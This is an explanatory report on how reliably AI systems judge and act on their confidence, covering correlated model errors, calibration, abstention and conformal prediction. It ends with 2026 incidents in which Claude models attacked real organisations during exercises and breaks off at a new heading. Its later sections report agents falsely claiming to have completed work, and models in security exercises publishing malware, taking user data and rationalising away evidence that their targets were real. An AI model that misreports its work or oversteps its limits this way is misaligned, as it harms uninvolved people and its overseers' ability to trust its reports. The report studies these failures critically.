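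*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding sources shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below *rs*². With ten sources and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.55*s*², about the same as with 1.8 independent sources. A thousand sources with the same correlation would be equivalent to just under two independent ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) describes this lower limit as a classical result and gives a counterpart for majority votes.

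### Programs that failed together

Engineers tried to exploit independence through N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among their outputs determines the result. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that computed from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly checked program.

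Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half the faults affected more than one program, though the students hadn't discussed their work. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the computer's limited precision. Others checking whether three points lay on a line forgot that the angle they formed could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Using students from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the common faults in the preliminary analysis all appeared in programs from both.

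Voting would still have been worthwhile. On average, a single program failed about 702 times. The published counts of joint failures imply that, in a randomly chosen group of three programs, two or more would have failed on the same test about 37 times, a nineteenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 1. Knight and Leveson concluded only that such systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, and they warned that their result might not extend to other problems.

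Language models have made extra versions of a program easier to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes one experiment in which a vote among three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models gave less than half of the improvement expected if their errors were independent, and the choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompts.

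### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

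Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did models with the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. This is a reason to doubt that better models will make better juries, though they also make fewer errors to share. Random choice is a low baseline for measuring this agreement, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone. But a tempting option is also a shared cause of error, and a vote can't remove its effect.

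*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. Sometimes all 37 gave the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

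That paper attributes the vote's poor result to correlated errors, but some of it may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. It also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answer. The figure is weak evidence for this, because on questions with four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

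Shared errors also affect numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme cases. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.65 makes 15 models worth about 1.5 independent ones. Errors weren't noticeably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models, so choosing models from different families may not help much.

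Shared errors also make it less reliable to use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues marked models' answers against those of another model instead of the correct answers. This overrated models less accurate than the one used as the marker, because any error they shared with it was marked as correct. If the photographer's assistant sends its conclusion to a second model, the second model may approve it only because both have learned the same mistake about "Sync".

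### Asking one model many times

A model generates text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Developers often take the most common of many answers, a method called self-consistency. In the experiment with small models, repeated estimates from one model scattered almost independently around that model's average for the question. Averaging them therefore removes the scatter but leaves any error in the model's average.

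Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, of which 80% are ordinary and 20% are misleading. It is right 90% of the time on the ordinary questions and 20% of the time on the misleading ones, so a single answer is right 76% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). A majority vote over very many answers to each question gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time. Voting improves overall accuracy but reduces accuracy on the misleading questions from 20% to almost zero.

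The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fundamental tension in jury theorems. Once we hold fixed everything that influences all the voters, such as shared evidence, their remaining errors may well be independent. But in some of those fixed circumstances each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's other assumption. His theorem requires both assumptions to hold at once, and in realistic cases they almost never do.

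*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make an AI system's answers in a mathematics competition more independent by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The approach failed, and the model's underlying ability mattered far more. The paper also calculates how much correlated errors reduce the value of extra votes. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, eight attempts are equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones.

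### What agreement can and can't establish

Philosophers have studied the same problem as a question of coherence, or how beliefs or reports support one another. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several relatively unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because witnesses whose stories were false could have told any of a huge number of others.

Suppose two people independently try to remember which of 100 boxes holds a hard drive. Each is right 30% of the time, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the other 99 boxes. The chance that both are right is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The chance that both are wrong but name the same box is 0.7 × 0.7/99, or about 0.5%. So when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time, even though each alone is right only 30% of the time.

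Lewis thought this works only if each witness has some credibility to begin with, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independent agreement could be enough by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that, under the usual definition of independence, reports that are individually worthless remain worthless together. In the boxes example, if both people guess at random, they are both right 0.01% of the time and agree on a wrong box 0.99% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they have the right box is therefore 1%, the same as before either spoke.

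Some philosophers reject the definitions in this proof. Michael Huemer, who had earlier argued against BonJour, later proposed different definitions under which agreement could raise the probability, though he showed only that this is possible. Ted Poston thinks the result comes from treating coherence in terms of probability and doesn't apply to theories based on how well beliefs explain one another. These replies may successfully defend coherence as an account of justification, but they don't help someone deciding whether to delete a folder, because she needs to know the probability that a copy exists.

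Olsson and Shogenji (2004) found in *Can we trust our memories?* that Lewis's positive claim also depends on the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. Applied to errors, the principle treats each wrong answer as equally likely, but language models' errors are not spread evenly. If the two people in the example chose the same wrong box in 87% of the cases where both were wrong, as the models did with Colombian law, they would be right only about 17% of the time when they agreed. An answer they agreed on would then deserve less trust than an answer from one person.

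Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, showed that we can't judge how probable a set of claims is from how well the claims fit together, even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. They compared two pairs of claims, each claim from a separate source. In the table, a good source is ten times as likely to report a claim when it is true as when it is false, and a weak source is twice as likely.

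| Pair of claims | Both true, before any report | Only one true | Neither true | Both true, after reports from good sources | Both true, after reports from weak sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often true separately | 20% | 70% | 10% | 74% | 35% |
| Usually true or false together | 10% | 10% | 80% | 85% | 29% |

The second pair is more probable than the first when the sources are good, and less probable when they are weak. So whichever pair we call more coherent, it will sometimes be the less probable one. The pairs weren't equally probable at the start, but Bovens and Hartmann found the same reversal with sets of three claims that were. An assistant that finds that its notes, its reasoning and a web page agree therefore still has to assess how reliable each one is.

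### When every route runs through one network

The photographer's assistant reads the disk listing, its notes, the program's settings and her messages with the same weights, usually in the same context. Suppose those weights lead it to take "synced" to mean "copied". It will then treat a "Synced" label as evidence of a copy, record in its notes that a copy exists, infer the same from the settings, and misunderstand the photographer when she says that everything has synced. All four apparent sources therefore share one mistake about a word. Among people, too, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared language, concepts and methods as common causes that lead voters to err together.

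However, routes that rely on the same network don't share every error. People also see, remember and reason with one brain, and can still correct a mistaken memory by looking. Two routes are more independent when each relies less on the network's interpretation. If an ordinary program compares every file on the disk with its copy and reports "0 files differ", the network only has to read that report correctly. When the assistant instead judges from thumbnails that two folders look alike, the result depends almost entirely on the network's interpretation.

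Von Neumann's limit also applies here, because a network that weighs the evidence from all the routes and makes the final decision is the machine's last part. If it draws the wrong conclusion in 1% of cases even when the evidence is right, better evidence alone won't bring the error rate below about 1%. An ordinary program that blocks the deletion unless every file has a matching copy would catch many of those errors.

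### Where independence comes from

Duplicating hardware works well against wear. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, engineers generally accept that parts wear out independently, but it isn't obvious that design mistakes are independent too. Three hard drives of the same model will usually wear out at different times, whereas three copies of a program contain the same bug. Running a second copy of the assistant is mostly like running a second copy of the program.

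Sensors are more independent when they measure different physical quantities, as the Cruise taxi's cameras and wheel sensors did. Glare that blinds a camera needn't affect lidar. But different sensors can still go wrong for the same reason, such as a power failure or an error in the software that combines their readings.

Different training data should help for the same reason, but the fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their training data differ. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that companies train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and use the same tests. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without sharing training data of this kind, perhaps because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. So even models trained on entirely separate texts would probably share some errors.

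Physical tests and formal proofs are more independent because the model's opinion doesn't determine the result. But they can still reflect the model's mistakes about what needs checking. If the model assumes that all the wedding photographs are in the Pictures folder, and its test program checks only that folder, the test won't reveal that the edited ones are somewhere else.

The photographer might notice that mistake, since she knows what she edited. Kim and colleagues cite work which found that people's answers on creative tasks differ from one another more than language models' do. But the photographer should look at the drive before reading the assistant's conclusion. Afterwards she is a less independent check, because she may look only for what the assistant told her to expect.

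Independent sources are also useful when they disagree, even if nobody can tell which is right. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that ran two different programs and disconnected itself if their results differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The photographer's assistant could likewise refuse to delete anything unless all its routes agreed. Three independent routes that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong in only one in 1,000 cases. With the shared cause that misleads them all in 5% of cases, they would all be wrong about 50 times as often.

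Developers can estimate how much two routes share by counting the cases where both are wrong. If each is wrong in 100 of 1,000 test cases, independent errors would coincide in about 10 cases, while the shared cause in the example would make both routes wrong in about 53. This count becomes impractical when errors are very rare. Independent routes that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together about once in 100 million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence between programs that have to be at least this reliable.

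## Do AI systems know when they are likely to be wrong?

The photographer's assistant can apply her 99% threshold to its belief about the backup only if it can estimate how likely that belief is to be true. The threshold protects her only if this estimate falls when the assistant is more likely to be wrong.

### Scoring ten claims

Suppose the assistant makes ten claims about which folders have a copy. It is 90% confident in five of them, and four of those are true. It is 60% confident in the other five, and two of those are true. To measure its calibration, we group the claims by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. The gaps are 10 points (90% confidence against 80% accuracy) and 20 points (60% against 40%). The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size, which here is 15 points, or 0.15.

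An assistant that gave all ten claims 60% confidence would have an ECE of zero, because six of the ten are true. But the photographer couldn't use those scores to decide which folders to check first.

The Brier score takes this into account. For each claim, we take the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), square it, and average the results. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, a true claim adds 0.01 and a false one 0.81. At 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The first assistant's ten claims add up to 2.25, so its Brier score is 0.225, while the assistant that always says 60% scores 0.24. The first assistant does better despite its worse ECE because it is more confident, on average, in true claims than in false ones. If it lowered its confidence levels from 90% and 60% to 80% and 40%, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.2.

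Researchers measure that separation with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The first assistant's AUROC is 0.71 both before and after it lowers its figures. The assistant that always says 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence from the probability it assigns to the words in its answer, from how often its answers to the same question agree, from a confidence score it generates, or from a classifier applied to its activations.

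A model already computes the probability of each word it writes, so using that probability to measure its confidence takes no extra computation. This works best when the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test. In free text, the probability reflects doubt about the phrasing as well as doubt about the fact. For example, a model that gives "Paris" 40% and "It's Paris" 35% has given the city at least 75% in total. The same probability can also correspond to different levels of accuracy in different models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%, but GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its answers with similar probabilities.

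Measuring confidence from repeated answers avoids the problem of phrasing. If seven of a model's ten answers to a question mean Paris, its confidence in Paris is 70%. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found this figure well calibrated in models that had only been through pretraining, as long as they answered in a word or a sentence. They explain this by the fact that pretraining tends to correct miscalibration, as described earlier. But that correction is possible only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is harder when it reasons at length first, and the figure was indeed no longer well calibrated when models used a chain of thought. This method also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time.

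The simplest method is to ask the model for its confidence as a number, which can be used even on models whose internals are secret. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the number is only more text. A model produces it by imitating how people talk when they feel sure, which doesn't teach it how often those people are right. Training can change this, but the format of the answer matters. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model facing uncertain cases wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it answered in words and 80% when it gave a number.

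A classifier can detect uncertainty that a model doesn't express. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model an extra output and trained it to predict, before the model answered, whether the answer would be right. Its AUROC was 0.864 on trivia (the subject it was trained on) and 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a story. Its calibration on new tasks was often poor. Training such a classifier requires questions with known answers, preferably of the kind the system will face.

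### What preference training did to calibration

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested three early language models in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* and found them badly calibrated. Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models with no training beyond pretraining were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if they could see the options. The models could also judge their own written answers fairly well after seeing a few examples of the task.

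This calibration deteriorated when developers trained models on human preferences. Such training rewards answers people like, which raises their probability whether or not the model's accuracy justifies it. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored calibration by dividing the scores used to compute the model's probabilities by 2.5. On a question with two options, this would lower a probability of 99% to about 86%. Kalai and colleagues reprint histograms that show a similar loss of calibration in OpenAI's GPT-4.

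The repair still works on some later models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a smaller pretrained model to rescale GPT-4o's confidence, which cut its ECE from 21.2% to 7.0% without an answer key. But rescaling all the confidence scores by the same rule leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help a model that is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

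### Newer models, stated doubt and abstention

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers to six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic questions and mostly underconfident on easier ones about science and reading, a pattern that psychologists have long seen in people.

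In one set of questions, models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and estimated the chance that the guess was close. When the guess had to be within a year, their average estimate was 34.2%, while the true chance, calculated from American life tables, was 9.6%. Across the whole set, models marketed for reasoning had an average expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. These models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

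Reasoning models do worse on tests of whether they abstain when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions that have no known answer, leave out necessary information or rest on a false premise. Training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can represent its doubt and still answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) argues that reasoning models internally represent that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers. In work that *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites, classifiers predicted from a model's activations whether it needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96, well above that of the model's own written reasoning.

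Developers report mixed results for current models. In July 2026, Anthropic said it had found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate is 4.2%, down from 12.2%. That helps users, but a model can hallucinate less because it knows more or because it abstains more, and only abstaining more would show better knowledge of its own limits. By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

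Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), such training led a model to express low confidence in most of its wrong answers. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training aimed at calibration, stated confidence on programming problems still clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers.

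### Agents judging their own work

Being able to inspect its finished work doesn't seem to help an agent much in judging whether that work is correct, even though it gives the agent more evidence than a model has when answering a trivia question. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

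| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column is more worrying. Kaddour and colleagues could rescale GPT's estimates to an ECE of 0.01, but the rescaled estimates would still barely separate good solutions from bad. Estimates made before work began separated them slightly better for all three models, though the differences were too small to rule out chance. Seeing a plausible solution may make the reviewer more confident, even if the solution is wrong.

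The reviewer was less overconfident when told to look for bugs first. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of being correct, but the repair failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, having noticed that a later part of the program would still drop the missing field. The instruction lowered Gemini's and Claude's confidence more on bad solutions than on good ones, as one would want, although the sample was again small. It lowered GPT's confidence equally on both.

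Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that all the Claude Sonnet models they tested became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.5's estimates of its chance of success fell as the work progressed, but by about as much on tasks it completed as on tasks it failed. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't settle whether confidence usually rises or falls during a task. Neither study gives much reason to rely on an agent's estimate halfway through a task.

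An agent's final report may also contradict its own records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review file collections small enough to fit in their contexts. A file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. Even so, the agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

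The agents in this test weren't asked for a confidence figure, so the test can't show whether they misjudged their work or misreported it. It does show that having the relevant information in the context isn't enough to ensure an accurate report. Admissions of failure seem to deserve more trust than claims of completion. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the record contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

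An agent can also check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded them to a different place from the one the request was tracking. More tests of the code would have raised its confidence without revealing the mistake.

### Answering fewer questions

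A system whose confidence figures are even moderately informative can lower its error rate by answering only when it is more confident, which is called selective answering. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the assistant from the ten-claim example makes all ten claims, its coverage is 100% and its risk is 40%. If it makes only the five in which it has 90% confidence, its coverage falls to 50% and its risk to 20%. An assistant that is equally confident in every claim can't lower its risk this way.

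The better a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, the fewer questions it has to leave unanswered to limit its errors. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small model used the average probability of its words to decide which science questions to answer. To keep its errors to 10%, it could answer 0.9% of the questions. When it instead judged whether each answer was correct and used that judgement as its confidence, it could answer 46.3%. The improvement was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

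The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed can set how confident the system must be before it answers. A right answer gains *B* = 1 point and a wrong one loses *C* = *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Multiplying the top and bottom of the action threshold, *C*/(*B* + *C*), by 1 − *t* gives *t*/(1 − *t* + *t*), which is *t*, so answering raises the expected score only when the system's confidence is above *t*. If *t* is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the assistant would score 6 − 4 × 3 = −6 by making all ten claims but 4 − 3 = 1 by making only those it held with 90% confidence.

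Telling a model the penalty doesn't reliably make it behave this way. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points, and the models almost never abstained, perhaps because earlier training had rewarded guessing. Training models on the rule looks more promising. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained models to answer more or less readily depending on the confidence target in the prompt, which an earlier method had failed to achieve.

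Abstaining also makes an AI system less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini declined about half of the questions, and a photographer whose assistant did that would soon stop asking it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one, which lets it give a guarantee about errors even when the model's own probabilities are inaccurate. The mathematician Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed it over several decades.

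Suppose the assistant has to say which of three drives holds a folder, and the photographer will accept a set of drives that misses the right one 10% of the time. She collects 99 earlier cases with known answers. For each, she calculates an error score, which is one minus the probability the assistant gave to the right drive. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th, say 0.85. (In general, with *n* cases and an error rate of *α*, she takes the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.) For a new folder, she keeps every drive whose score would be 0.85 or less, meaning those with a probability of at least 15%. If the assistant gives the blue drive 70%, the red one 20% and the grey one 10%, the set is blue and red.

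If the new case resembles the old ones, the score of its right drive is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right drive. The guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the sets are larger and less useful. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 earlier cases, because with fewer the method has to keep every drive in the set.

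The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hold even when the sets for one subgroup are often wrong. If nine in ten folders are ordinary and their sets are right 95% of the time, the sets for the rest could be right only 45% of the time and the average would still be 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of case are impossible in general. The photographer could calibrate separately for wedding folders, but she would need enough earlier wedding cases.

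She could also misread what the guarantee covers. For example, an assistant might use sets with a 99% guarantee to judge whether a copy exists, yes or no, and delete only when the set contains "yes" alone. A set containing both answers is never wrong, so if half of all sets contain both, all the errors fall in the other half. The error rate there is 2%, twice what she thought she was accepting. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) mentions versions of the method that aim instead for a chosen accuracy among the cases a system answers.

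Distribution shift removes the guarantee. If an update to the backup program changes what "Synced" means, the earlier cases no longer resemble the new ones, and the 90th score no longer applies. Statisticians have corrections for changes in the mix of inputs, but these don't cover an update that changes the right answer for the same input.

### Errors that leave no trace

This report began with two identical copies of the assistant, one on a computer with working backups and one on a computer where the backup program stopped silently in June. Both copies have the same weights and context, so they have the same activations, state the same confidence and give the same spread of answers when asked repeatedly. Any confidence figure computed from these must be the same on both computers, so even a better measure of confidence could not show which one has working backups.

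That figure can still be calibrated. If 95% of computers with a glowing backup icon have working backups, 95% is the right confidence for both copies. But the photographer can't tell from it whether her own backups work. And if a faulty update stops the backups on half of all computers without changing anything the assistant sees, the assistant's confidence will stay at 95%.

Some errors leave detectable traces, although Ackermann and Emanuilov think a model can never detect that it lacks a fact. The classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained predicted a model's errors far better than chance. A model that invents a birthday, for example, tends to give a different date each time. But if a model learned from thousands of outdated help pages that "Sync" only copies files, it will give the same wrong answer every time, and its activations may look much as they do when it is right.

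To lower its confidence in cases of the second kind, the assistant needs information it doesn't already have. On the computer where backups stopped in June, it would get some by trying to open the backup copy of a picture taken in July.

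## Do AI systems act on what they say they believe?

Suppose the photographer's assistant says it is 95% sure that her pictures are backed up, and that figure is well calibrated. Her 99% threshold protects the pictures only if the assistant acts on the figure. It could state 95%, note that this is below the threshold, and delete the folder anyway.

### Knowing the right button and pressing another

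Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied this gap with a gambling task. A model chooses among several buttons, each of which pays a partly random reward with its own average, and has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. The best button so far is a safe choice, but an untried one might pay better. An algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) balances the two by scoring each button. In a common version, a button that has paid an average of *m* over *n* presses, out of *t* presses in total, scores

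*m* + √(2 ln *t*/*n*).

The square root is a bonus for buttons with few presses. After ten presses, a button pressed eight times with an average of 0.6 scores 1.36, while a button pressed twice with an average of 0.4 scores 1.92, so the algorithm presses the second button next. An untried button has an unlimited score, so the algorithm tries every button before it repeats one.

The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a mid-sized Google model from 2024, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It calculated correctly which button to press 87% of the time, but pressed that button in only 21% of those cases. In 58% of them, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried, although an untried one scored higher. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%.) An assistant with the same weakness could write that it should open the backup drive before deleting a folder,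 then delete the folder without opening the drive.

Gemma2's main problem seems to have been that it explored too little. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the algorithm. Training two smaller versions on the rewards they earned also improved their choices. The gap between knowing and doing can therefore shrink. However, results from a model of this size and age are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

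### Testing stated probabilities against choices

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. If it does, its action should give us no information about the truth beyond what its stated probability already gives.

Suppose the assistant, for each of 100 folders, states a 90% chance that a copy exists, then deletes 60 folders and keeps 40. Copies exist for 58 of the deleted folders and 32 of the kept ones, so its 90% is exactly calibrated. But 97% of the deleted folders had a copy, compared with 80% of the others, so its choices contain information that its stated figure doesn't. The paper tests for this extra information by checking whether a program trained to predict the truth from the stated probability and the action does better than one trained on the probability alone.

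An assistant that deleted folders at random would pass this test, because random choices carry no information about backups. We also need to know whether the model's choices change at the right probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) works out each model's implied threshold, the stated probability at which it switches from one action to the other. An assistant that understood the photographer's costs would switch at 99%. If it started deleting at 90%, it would either be ignoring her costs or acting on a different probability from the one it stated.

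Weaker models' thresholds moved when the researchers described the same decision in equivalent words, but the strongest models' thresholds largely stayed the same. The paper concludes that even the weaker models have something like degrees of belief, because their actions vary systematically across the wordings. But a model doesn't necessarily choose an action by reproducing the number it would have stated and applying a rule to it.

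A third approach decodes a belief from the model's activations instead of using the figure the model states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures how far a model's action departs from the one that its decoded belief and inferred preferences would favour. Written reasoning narrowed this gap, in one comparison from 0.467 to 0.268, but it also made the decoded belief less definite. Consistency between belief and action therefore does not guarantee a better belief, because a model can achieve it by changing either its action to suit its belief or its belief to suit an action it has already begun.

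### The 2026 Claude incidents

Models much stronger than Gemma2 did real harm in 2026 while giving a false account of their situation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden information. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises, and in six runs they got into the systems of three real organisations.

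Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' details and deleted an account. An unreleased research model, whose practice target had gone offline, broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised that the organisation was real.

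The July report said that in most cases the models had acted under a false belief about whether their surroundings were real. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) said the company should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude said it believed.

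By then Anthropic had found a seventh run, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried eight times to abandon it, but the command to quit didn't work. It then got into an outside organisation's machine. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Anthropic has studied this run less closely than the other three incidents.

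### Evidence that Mythos 5 explained away

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if it was on the real internet, publishing the software would be a real attack and "NOT okay". As Anthropic reported in July, it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers around it showed the year as 2026. The date was correct but probably later than the model's training text, which may be why the model took it for a mistake by whoever had built the exercise.

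To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that a system was real, Anthropic showed the result of each tool call to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% as signs of a real system. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

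This comparison probably overstates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the original model was free to ignore it. The copies also hadn't seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to start out more sceptical. But a short calculation shows that this initial scepticism can't justify discounting almost every later clue.

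Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated. It then finds ten independent clues, each twice as likely to appear if the surroundings are real. Each clue halves the odds of a simulation, so all ten divide them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds are now 99 to 1,024, or about 10 to 1 that the surroundings are real. Real surroundings become the more likely option after the seventh clue, because 2⁷ is 128, which is greater than 99.

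Now suppose the model interprets each clue in light of its earlier conclusion that this is a simulation. It reasons that a good simulation would include such a detail, so it treats the clue as equally likely either way. That multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay at 99 to 1 however many clues it sees.

The evidence can also fail to accumulate if the model weighs each clue correctly but separately. A single clue cuts the odds only to 49.5 to 1, still strongly in favour of a simulation. If the model records only the verdict, "simulated", and starts again from 99 to 1 at the next clue, no number of such clues will change its verdict. And if it treats realistic detail as a sign of an especially elaborate simulation, counting each clue as twice as likely in a simulation, ten clues raise the odds to about 100,000 to 1. Mythos 5 did something like this. When it found many real internet addresses,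 it called its surroundings a very elaborate simulation, and it assumed that the outside systems that installed its software were scripted actors.

Treating the clues as independent favours the critics of Mythos 5, because a designer who copied one feature of the real internet would probably copy others. Ten realistic details might therefore count as only two or three. The July report points out that such exercises commonly contain realistic details. But the model didn't have to conclude that its target was real in order to stop. If harming a stranger is 99 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good, the model should continue only if it is at least 99% confident that it is in a simulation. Odds of 99 to 1 only just reach that threshold, and a single clue lowers the model's confidence to 98%.

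### Changing what Mythos 5 said without changing what it did

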